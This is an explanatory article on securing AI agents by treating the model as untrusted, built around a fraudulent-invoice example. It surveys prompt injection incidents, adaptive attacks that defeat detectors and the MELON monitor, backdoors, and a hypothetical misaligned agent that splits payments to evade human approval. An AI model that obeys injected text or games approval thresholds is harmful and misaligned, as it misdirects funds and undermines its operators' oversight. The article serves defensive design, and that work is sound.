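# Designing AI deployments on the assumption that the model is already compromised

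## What does it mean to assume that the model is compromised?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools through which it can act, such as email, files, a browser or a payment system. Some security engineers design agents on the assumption that the model inside is already compromised, meaning that its outputs serve aims its operator does not share. They let the model read, plan and propose actions, but they put the safeguards that matter in ordinary software outside the model, where they should hold whatever the model produces. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an increasingly prominent line of work. Most of its ideas are much older than language models and come from research on shared computers in the 1970s and 1980s and from later work on corporate networks.

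### A purchasing agent pays the wrong account

A hypothetical company buys cartons from a supplier and uses an agent to read supplier email, look up orders and pay invoices. The model itself only takes in text and produces text, so it needs a harness to act as an agent. The harness is the ordinary software that runs the model, passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is a short structured request in the model's output that names a tool and fills in its arguments, for instance a payment tool with a supplier, an amount and an account number. The harness runs the matching program and returns the result to the model as text, and the loop repeats until the task ends.

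On an ordinary day, the supplier emails an invoice for $8,400. The harness gives the model the email and the company's standing instructions. The model produces a call to look up the order, and the harness queries the database, which returns a record showing 600 cartons delivered and $8,400 owed. The model then produces a payment call, and the harness sends the money using the company's bank credential.

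Now suppose that a fraudster sends the invoice. The email looks the same except for a few extra lines addressed to whatever system processes payments. In them, the fraudster gives a new account number and claims that the finance department has already approved the change and wants no further queries about it. These lines reach the model in the same stream of text as the company's own instructions. If the model follows them, it produces a payment call that has the right supplier and amount and matches a real order, but has the wrong account number. The harness doesn't check that number against anything, so $8,400 goes to the fraudster, who didn't have to steal a password or break into a server.

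Engineers call this prompt injection. Someone plants text in content that an agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, a user types the malicious text. In indirect injection, as with the carton invoice, the text arrives inside a web page, a document or a tool's output.

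Developers do train models to ignore such lines, but engineers who assume a compromised model expect the bad payment call anyway and work on what happens to it next. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* gives a similar hypothetical example, in which ordinary code checks each invoice approval that a procurement agent proposes. The code rejects anything above $50,000, accepts only suppliers on an approved register, and requires human review above $10,000. When the agent proposes to pay $1.2 million, the code rejects the request before it reaches any payment system.

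Those limits alone would not have stopped the carton company's fraudulent payment, which was for $8,400 and made out to an approved supplier. The approval call in the O'Reilly example has only two arguments, supplier and amount. If the payment software then takes the account number from the company's own supplier register, the email cannot change it. If the tool instead accepts an account number from the model, the payment passes every check and goes to the wrong account.

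### Hostile input, tampering and misalignment

The fraudulent email is an attack through hostile input that needs no access to the model's internals. In September 2025 researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed a real attack of this type, ForcedLeak, which O'Reilly recounts. They put instructions in the description field of a web form that fed a company's customer records on Salesforce's agent platform. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent to process the record containing them. The agent then did what the employee wanted and also sent customer data to an outside server.

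Hostile input usually affects a model only while it is in the model's context, so a new session clears it unless the system has saved it to memory. In an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app, a malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's "Memories" feature, and the app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker. Similarly, a purchasing agent that saved the note "carton supplier has changed banks" would redirect payment for every later invoice from that supplier, even after someone deleted the email that made the claim.

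Tampering changes the model itself. An attacker might poison its training data, retrain it on a small malicious set or replace the file that holds its parameters. This can create a backdoor. For example, the model might pay invoices correctly for months, then send money elsewhere when an invoice carries a particular order code. A filter for suspicious instructions would find none in that invoice, and starting a new session would not help, because the fault is in the parameters. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) warns that one malicious code change, compromised software dependency or hijacked package account can spread a backdoor to hundreds of thousands of deployed agents.

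A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. This can happen without an attacker, as a result of training conducted in good faith. For example, a purchasing model rewarded in training for closing invoices quickly might learn to split a $15,000 invoice into two payments that each fall below the threshold for human approval. The Frontier Model Forum's brief uses "misaligned agent actions" more broadly, for any consequential action outside the intended scope, including those caused by prompt injection. The narrower sense is more useful here because a company can screen every email and verify every file and still have a misaligned model.

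These differences matter a great deal for preventing or detecting a compromise, but they matter less at the point of payment, where each route can end in the same tool call that should not go through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, states its goal as preventing prohibited actions whether they result from manipulation, plain error or a misaligned objective. Its eleven case studies all involve outside attackers, however, so for tampering and misalignment the claim is supported more by reasoning than by cases. A separate field, AI control, starts from misalignment.

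### Older sources of the idea

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual protection was a barrier around the machine and a uniform clearance for everyone inside it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explained that this was no longer enough, because a malicious user with legitimate access is already past the barrier and can write programs to seize control of the machine. Manufacturers had never designed for such a user and had treated apparent violations as accidents. Every known team of testers hired to break into such systems had succeeded, and Anderson noted that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown.

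The study's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run every time, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell operating system of the day did not meet these requirements. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting for a user. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to test. Anderson's design treats the user as "presumed malicious", regardless of how many Air Force programmers actually were malicious.

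Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, treated the program as the suspect. A customer runs a service that somebody else wrote, must give it confidential data, and wants to stop it from passing the data to its owner. Lampson described confinement as a constraint that the customer's system imposes on a program while it runs, not a property of the program. Engineers now treat a model they cannot inspect in much the same way. Confinement is hard because a program with no access to files or messages could still encode data in the bill it sends, or in how heavily it loads the machine. A restricted format for bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and closing it entirely would require letting the customer determine the bill. Lampson compared that arrangement to purchase orders in industrial procurement, and it also suits the carton company. If the company's model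 can write the reference line on a payment, it can send a little confidential data to whoever receives the money. Software that fills in the line and the amount from the order closes that path.

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, which they offered as warnings and not as absolute rules. Two of them recur throughout the work on agents:

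- **Complete mediation** is the requirement that every action pass the reference monitor, with no way round it. Saltzer and Schroeder extended this to start-up, recovery and maintenance, and were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval. A careful check on the payment tool achieves little if the purchasing agent also has a browser with an open session at the company's bank.
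- **Least privilege** means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and if someone does misuse a permission, investigators have fewer programs to examine. An agent that only sorts supplier email has no use for a bank credential.

A program can do harm without being malicious or even faulty. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no right to touch that file. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from both the user and the company and had no way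 to keep the two apart. The purchasing agent is in the same position, because its power to pay comes from the company and the account number comes from a stranger's email. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable permission to do one thing, which both identifies the object and authorises its use.

Network security has reached a similar view. Companies had long put a firewall around their internal network and trusted whatever was inside, so an intruder who got through could move about freely. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US standards institute in 2020, compares this to an airport, where everyone in the terminal counts as safe after one checkpoint. Under the alternative, which John Kindervag named "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester, the system doesn't trust a request based on where it comes from. It checks every request, as close as possible to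 the resource being protected. NIST's definition calls for accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Engineers use the term "assume breach" for the underlying habit of designing a system as if an attacker were already inside it.

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) applies the same approach to agents, but warns that traditional access controls will not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds. In the carton invoice case, the fraudulent payment came from the right machine, under the right identity, with a valid credential, so an identity check would have passed it. To catch it, the system would have had to check the action itself, in this case whether that invoice should be paid to that account.

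### What the system still has to trust

Every system has to rely on some of its parts, and the parts that must work correctly for its security to hold form its trusted computing base. "Trusted" here means that the system relies on the part, whether or not that reliance is justified. If the carton company's only protection is a sentence in the instructions, "pay only accounts on the supplier register", then the model belongs to the trusted computing base because it enforces the rule. Christodorescu and colleagues found this arrangement in many AI systems. Assuming that the model is compromised means removing it from the trusted computing base and having something else enforce the rules.

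For the purchasing agent, the line could run like this:

| Part of the system | Side | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model and everything it outputs | Untrusted | Any output may serve an attacker or an unintended aim |
| Supplier emails and attachments | Untrusted | Outsiders write them |
| The agent's saved notes | Untrusted | The model writes them |
| Payment gateway, which holds the bank credential | Trusted | It is the reference monitor for payments |
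| Payment rules and supplier register | Trusted | The gateway decides by them, so the model must have no way to edit them |
| Operating system and sandbox (the closed environment the agent runs in) | Trusted | They keep the agent from reaching the bank by another path |
| Approval screen and log | Trusted | Staff rely on them to see the real payment |

The order database is only partly trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generally places tools and their outputs outside the trusted base, except for components that enforcement needs. The gateway should therefore read the amount owed directly from the database instead of accepting the model's report of it. A delivery note in the same database is still untrusted text if the supplier typed it.

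It is also hard to decide whether the harness should be trusted. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, treats the model, the application code and the orchestration software around them as untrusted, and puts enforcement in a security kernel that contains them all. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes the harness as a natural control point, because an agent's actions pass through it. The carton company could follow both by splitting its harness. The software that assembles text for the model and relays its calls would stay outside the trusted base, while a small separate gateway would hold the bank credential and decide which calls to allow.

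Engineers also have to define what counts as permission. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security scheme for multi-agent systems, treats natural-language instructions from any source as data, never as authorisation. A purchasing manager who types "pay this one today" gives the agent a task, but the authority to pay comes from signed records that the infrastructure holds and the model cannot alter.

A mistake on the trusted side defeats the rest of the design. In the ForcedLeak attack, the outside server used an address on Salesforce's own list of trusted destinations. The address's registration had lapsed, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. Supply-chain attacks can also reach the trusted side. The design already allows for a malicious software package that alters the model, but it fails if the same package is inside the payment gateway. Size is also still a problem, because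 even if a payment gateway is small enough to meet Anderson's third requirement, the operating system beneath it is far larger than the one Anderson rejected as untestable.

### A rule for design, not a forecast

Assuming that the carton company's model is compromised doesn't imply that it is hostile, or even that it probably is. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that treating the model as untrusted "neither assumes nor excludes" misalignment or a backdoor. The core of an operating system similarly has to handle any request from any program safely, because it cannot tell in advance which programs are malicious, even though most are not. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who may fall for a phishing email. The system should stay secure regardless of what that user does.

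The security argument doesn't depend on the model's character, so the company can replace the model without redoing the argument. A model that resists injection better is still worth having because fewer bad payment calls will reach the gateway, but its good record is no reason to loosen the gateway's rules. To decide how much inconvenience to accept, a company also needs an estimate of how often the model will go wrong, and the assumption doesn't provide one.

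What "compromised" covers also varies between threat models. The adversary in *Bounded Agents* can influence everything the model reads and writes but cannot operate across sessions, which excludes attacks like the one on ChatGPT's memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further in one respect, because it counts the model as a possible attacker of the trusted base itself. For the carton company, this would change how engineers write the gateway. A model that a fraudster has merely fooled will put a wrong account number in the account field, but a hostile model might put database code in the supplier-name field to try to make the gateway run it and rewrite the register.

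## Why not rely on making the model itself safe?

The carton company could skip much of this engineering if it could buy a model that always ignored instructions hidden in invoices. Developers have worked on this for years, and the best models now resist most attempts. But training may never make a model resist all of them, and a fraudster can keep trying.

### Why prompt injection has no clean fix

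The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an argument for such a limit in December 2025, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It was written for security engineers who think prompt injection is a new version of a problem they already know how to solve.

SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a web form, a poorly written program pastes it into a larger command, and the database runs it. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database then treats the text as a value, whatever it contains. If somebody enters a deletion command in the carton company's supplier search, the database looks for a supplier with that name.

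Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token. The company's rule about approved accounts and the fraudster's lines in the invoice about a new account are both part of that sequence. Developers can put markers around the invoice, train the model to give the company's text priority, or scan for suspicious wording. David C regards all three as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

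This is why David C calls the comparison dangerous. Developers who believe it will expect an equivalent fix and build as if they had one. SQL injection became common because developers connected websites to databases before they adopted the protections. Attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of leaks before defaults improved. Companies are now putting language models into most applications, and there may be no equivalent of the parameterised query to end the breaches.

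David C prefers to compare the model to Hardy's confused deputy, except that engineers could repair Hardy's compiler, whereas a model is "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore ask what an outsider could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and limit that with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies fixed rules. Under a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A carton supplier isn't allowed to send money from the company's bank account, so a model reading the supplier's email shouldn't be either. Applied literally, this rule would prevent the purchasing agent from doing its job, which requires it to read suppliers' emails and send payments, though designs that enforce policy in code try to preserve more of that job. David C suggests that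 a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

The argument is a reason to doubt any guarantee, but it doesn't give a failure rate. It is also partly a prediction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls its version a conjecture and leaves open whether someone could build a practical model that provably separates instructions from data. The paper says separation alone would probably not be enough, because false data can corrupt a tool call without any instruction. The carton fraudster could leave out the lines addressed to the payment system and print a new account number under "bank details". A model that followed no instructions in the invoice might still copy that number into the payment call.

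### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

An attack success rate is the share of attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. By 2025, papers proposing new defences often reported rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 such defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

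Earlier evaluators had mostly replayed known attack texts or run general-purpose attack software with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Their software proposed texts, measured how the defended model responded, and used the results to write better ones. One version used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the attacks. Another kept the most successful texts and had a model suggest variations, and a third used the target model's internal calculations to choose changes. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

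Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, 2% of fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adaptive ones. Of the four detectors tested, which are separate models that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

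A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The adaptive attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked. Knowing this raised the rate to 95%, because the attacker could add a line telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only writing a summary.

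Many of the successful texts read like office procedure. One got past a detector by presenting the deletion of a file as the company's policy for logging rescheduled meetings. The fraudulent carton invoice works the same way, with its claim that the finance department has approved the change. A detector strict enough to stop it would probably stop a lot of honest supplier email too.

These attackers had advantages that a fraudster may lack, including plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, continuous access to the detector's confidence score. The team tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The figures are also more than a year old and may not apply to current models. They do show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts.

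### Injection success rates in late 2026

Developers now publish both kinds of test. Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) begins with a fixed set. The security company Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, covering 37 scenarios, and ran the tests. Anthropic reported results only for models that the competitors had not targeted. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust of the other developers' models, and between 24% and 53% for most of them. The carton company's choice of model therefore matters a great deal.

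The card's other tests are harder. For coding and computer use, Gray Swan trained attack software on the same scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. For browsing, the attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, with ten attempts each. The extra safeguards are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and, in the browser test, a classifier that can also block the model's tool calls.

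| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Using a computer through its screen | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

Attack success rates for the same model therefore range from zero to 57% within one document, depending on the attacker, the setting and the safeguards. Anthropic describes the stronger coding attacker as a stress test, because real attackers rarely know the target deployment or get so many tries.

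All the successful attacks behind the 57% went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content flags a request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in that test led to a successful attack. That is encouraging about Fable 5.1, but customers use a system that includes both models.

Independent testers have found gaps that commissioned tests missed. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier replaces the user's approval of actions. Anthropic hired a vendor to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5 in this mode, and none succeeded. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) then described an attack that starts when a user asks for a summary of a website. It made the agent run the attacker's code in 60% to 80% of a small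 number of trials. The two results are compatible because the vendor tested 72 particular scenarios and wunderwuzzi looked for another one. Even if the vendor's 720 attempts had been a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

Other researchers had similar success. In July, Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (2026) that four teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Models also change faster than the tests accumulate. A successor to the model in the table came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

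### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 500, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.995^500, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt.

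| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% |

If the model is made ten times more robust, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which is not much of an obstacle when each attempt is an email. To keep the risk that any of 500 attempts succeeds below 1%, the company would need to hold the attacker's success rate to about 0.002% per attempt, or one in 50,000. A tester would have to see roughly 150,000 independent attempts all fail to be reasonably confident of a rate that low.

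But real attempts are not independent. Success depends heavily on the text and the situation, so successes cluster. If the 0.5% were an average over 200 deployments, one where every attack succeeds and 199 where none do, an attacker who picked one at random and tried 500 times would still have only a 0.5% chance. Test results fall between this extreme and the formula. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that one attack on a model using a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth. In the September card's computer-use test, five of 2,800 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario.

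Clustering helps a company that happens to be resistant, but it is less reassuring across many companies because a text that works once will often work again. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

An attacker who learns from failures, however, needs fewer attempts than the formula implies. The formula holds *p* fixed, but the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' experiments raised it from about 1% to more than 95% by revising their texts. They would then need one or two further attempts rather than hundreds.

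Early detection can change the result more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the company notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then permanently shuts the attacker out. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding becomes *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), however many attempts they had planned. With *p* at 0.5%, noticing 1% of failures cuts the chance to about 33%, and noticing 5% cuts it to about 9%.

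David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack. A payment gateway produces such a failure when it refuses an unregistered account. If the model silently ignores the fraudster's lines, no call fails, and the company may never learn that someone tried. Shutting a fraudster out is also hard when a new email address is free. The fraudster can also do some of the practice where the company can't see it. For instance, the attacks in Anthropic's browser test came from work on an older model and still succeeded against newer ones.

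### The case for relying on robust models

A company could still reasonably prefer a good model to elaborate controls around it. In Gray Swan's fixed test, attackers with 15 attempts had a 0.0% success rate against Fable 5.1 in the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to what the purchasing agent does. With all safeguards on, none of the 1,100 browser attacks worked. The alarming coding figures come from attackers who trained on the test itself. The clerk who would otherwise do the purchasing may also fall for a forged invoice.

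Outside controls also reduce utility, the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes. If a carton supplier changes banks, a gateway that pays only registered accounts will refuse the new account, as it would a fraudulent one, until somebody updates the register. Agents are useful partly because they can follow instructions in what they read, such as a manual for unfamiliar software, and a strict ban on doing so would make them much less useful. Some rules are also hard to write in code. For example, "Do not share sensitive data" requires judging what counts as sensitive, which a model can often do from context but a fixed rule often can't.

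*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and reduce speed and utility. But it argues that making models more robust is not enough by itself, and that something other than the model must authorise protected actions. It gives two reasons. First, natural-language instructions are ambiguous, so a model that enforces them has to infer what the operator meant to permit. Second, a model's behaviour is fragile. It can vary between runs, and even a model that always gives the same output for the same input may fail when an attacker changes the input slightly.

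Adding more models does not remove the problem. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat its input probes and its action classifier independently. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers optimised separate attacks on a model and its guard, then combined them to get past both. Nasr and colleagues also got past several stacked detectors. The table of Fable 5.1 results shows that two learned layers are better than one, but multiplying their failure rates would overstate the protection.

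The paper also claims three advantages for written policies. People can see which rule allowed or blocked an action. Engineers can check the rules and the code that enforces them against a specification, as well as testing them against known attacks. And if engineers narrow a policy, everything it already blocked stays blocked, as long as the enforcement still works. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because a change that stops one attack may allow another.

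This reply is convincing for the carton company's payments. "Pay only accounts on the register" is short and checkable, and it stops the fraudulent invoice however persuasive the text is, though it causes some delay when a supplier really does change banks. The reply is much weaker for tasks such as answering open-ended customer email, where the rules depend on meaning. The paper itself calls translating natural-language intentions into enforceable policy an open problem, and a gateway that enforces the wrong policy offers little protection. The paper also considers the objection that a sufficiently able model will break out of whatever confines it. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 made that objection harder to dismiss.

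### Advice from governments and from Anthropic

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, or whether the organisation could simplify or drop the task.

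One of their hypothetical cases resembles that of the carton company. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits its privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because they record every action under the identity of a trusted agent.

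To prevent this, the agencies recommend minimal permissions, a fresh authorisation check on every request, and separate, isolated agents for different functions, so that a failure in one doesn't spread. A person should approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. The guidance also covers misbehaviour that no attacker caused. It recommends work on the model itself, including adversarial training and injection filters, as one layer among several. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

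The guidance isn't entirely consistent. It advises limiting agents to low-risk tasks, but also describes how several agents and a human should jointly approve high-stakes actions. Most likely, the agencies expect some organisations to go further than they advise, or to move to high-stakes tasks gradually, since they also recommend widening an agent's access in phases. Paying invoices is hard to call low-risk, so under the strict advice, the carton company's agent could match invoices to orders and draft payments, and a clerk would send them.

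Anthropic's zero-trust framework, published in the same month, shares much of this. It starts from "assume breach" and sets out eight phases of work that cover identity, narrow permissions for each task, sandboxing, checks on inputs and outputs, and protection for the agent's memory. It emphasizes speed more, because AI has cut the time between finding a software flaw and having a working attack from months to hours. Anthropic offers three tiers of protection, which companies choose from based on their maturity and risk tolerance, while the agencies restrict what agents should do. The framework also includes compliance advice for healthcare, finance and government.

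Anthropic has a commercial interest in that difference. It sells the models that run these agents, and the framework's web page ends by inviting readers to use Claude Security, its product for finding vulnerabilities in code. It therefore gains more from advice on deploying agents safely than from advice to keep them away from sensitive work. This is little reason to doubt the controls, since the agencies recommend most of them too, and "assume breach" is an awkward slogan for a company selling robust models. But the interest bears directly on whether an agent should handle payments at all, so the carton company has good reason to give the agencies' advice more weight on that question.

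## How can a system act on a model's output without trusting it?

If the carton company lets its agent send payments, the payment gateway must act on calls from a model that has just read a stranger's email. Taking the account number from the supplier register can be enough to protect a payment, but many tasks have no such register. If a supplier asks for a copy of a contract, the agent has to find the right file and an address to send it to, and the call looks the same whether the address came from the supplier or from a fraudster. To deal with this, designers limit what a model can request and record where each value in the request came from.

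### Capabilities and information-flow control

In an ordinary tool call, the caller names an object and the system separately checks whether the caller may use it. A capability, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, combines the name and the permission. Suppose the gateway matches an invoice to an order and then creates a long random code that means "pay $8,400 to the carton supplier's registered account, once". The gateway keeps the code's meaning in its own table and gives the model only the code. The model can send the code back or not, but it can't change the amount or the account, and it has no realistic chance of guessing the code for another payment. The agent no longer has a general power to pay that a stranger's email could misdirect.

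Capabilities control access to information but not what happens to it afterwards. An agent allowed to read the order database and email suppliers can send one supplier's prices to another without exceeding its permissions. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling each piece of data, carrying the label along as programs use the data, and restricting where the data may go based on its label.

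*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents in a system called FIDES. The simplest labels mark data as public or secret (its confidentiality) and as trusted or untrusted (its integrity). When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive value of each. For example, a note that draws on the company's secret, trusted order record and a supplier's public, untrusted email is secret and untrusted. In a finer scheme, the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and only people on both lists may read the combined data. Policies refer to these labels. For example, a policy can require that the account number in a payment be trusted, or that an email contain only data its recipient may read.

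The model can't reliably supply these labels itself. Suppose two emails announce a change of bank in the same words, one from the supplier's finance department and one from a fraudster. Any fixed rule based only on the model's input and the user's request must treat the two emails alike, so it either accepts the fraud or refuses the genuine change. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses this argument to prove that no such rule can block every unauthorised action while still allowing the authorised ones. The emails differ only in who wrote them, so software outside the model has to record that.

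### Two models, one of which never reads the email

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model processes the outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them under variable names.

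Suppose the purchasing manager types "Pay the latest carton invoice":

1. The privileged model requests the supplier's latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1, and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the amount and account number in $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its answers as $VAR2 and $VAR3.
3. The privileged model produces a payment call with the supplier's name, $VAR2 and $VAR3. The controller fills in the values and sends the money.

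The fraudster's lines never reach the model that chooses the actions, so they can't add a second payment or make the agent email the order database to someone. But they reach the quarantined model, which may put the fraudster's account number in $VAR3. The $8,400 then goes to the wrong account, even though the plan is what the manager wanted.

Willison allowed one exception to the separation. If the controller can verify an answer, such as one category from a fixed list, it may show that answer to the privileged model. Willison still called the proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also trick the user into leaking private data, for instance through a summary that tells the user to paste the data, in scrambled form, into a website.

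### CaMeL tracks the origin of every value

Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, identified the $VAR3 problem in 2025 and designed CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with short programs. CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before any outside data arrives. For the carton invoice, the program might be:

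```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="carton supplier")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the order number and account", email)
order   = look_up_order(invoice.order_number)
pay(supplier="carton supplier", amount=order.amount_owed,
    account=invoice.account)
```

A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and records which sources each value came from and who may read it. (The CaMeL paper calls these records capabilities, but they are labels, not permissions in Hardy's sense.) Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against a human-written policy. If the policy requires account numbers to come from the manager or the supplier register, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the manager, because this number came from an email.

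The amount comes from the company's own database, but the email supplied the order number that determined which record the program looked up. A strict interpreter therefore treats the amount as influenced by the email too. A policy that required an amount free of outside influence would block this payment even if the invoice were genuine.

CaMeL protects the plan from injected text, but not completely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that untrusted data can still choose between branches already in the program. If the program pays urgent invoices today and others on Friday, whoever writes the invoice can choose when it is paid. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that the interpreter can also fail to track this influence. Suppose a program sets "hold payment" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the email mentions a dispute. If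 the email doesn't mention one, the value stays "no", and the interpreter may still label it as trusted, although the sender controlled it by leaving the dispute out.

Somebody also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and people who are asked for approval too often start to click "yes" out of habit. The privileged model has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so engineers must document that output's format in advance. CaMeL also relies on the privileged model to write the program honestly, which is a separate concern if that model is misaligned.

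### CapLite admits only what the user stated

Small models, which companies use to run agents cheaply or on their own machines, often fail to write a working program. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a system in which no model writes a program or a policy. Code derives the policy from the tools' descriptions. A tool is classed as a read tool if the first verb in its name and the first verb in its description are both words like "get" or "search". It is classed as a write tool if either verb is a word like "send" or "pay". CapLite refuses to run tools that fit neither rule.

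Code also sorts the arguments of each write tool into free text, dates and times, choices from a fixed list, and authority arguments. Authority arguments are all the rest, such as recipients, amounts, accounts and the identifiers of files or records, and they decide whom or what the write affects.

Suppose the manager types "Pay $8,400 to the carton supplier, account 55201187, for the latest invoice":

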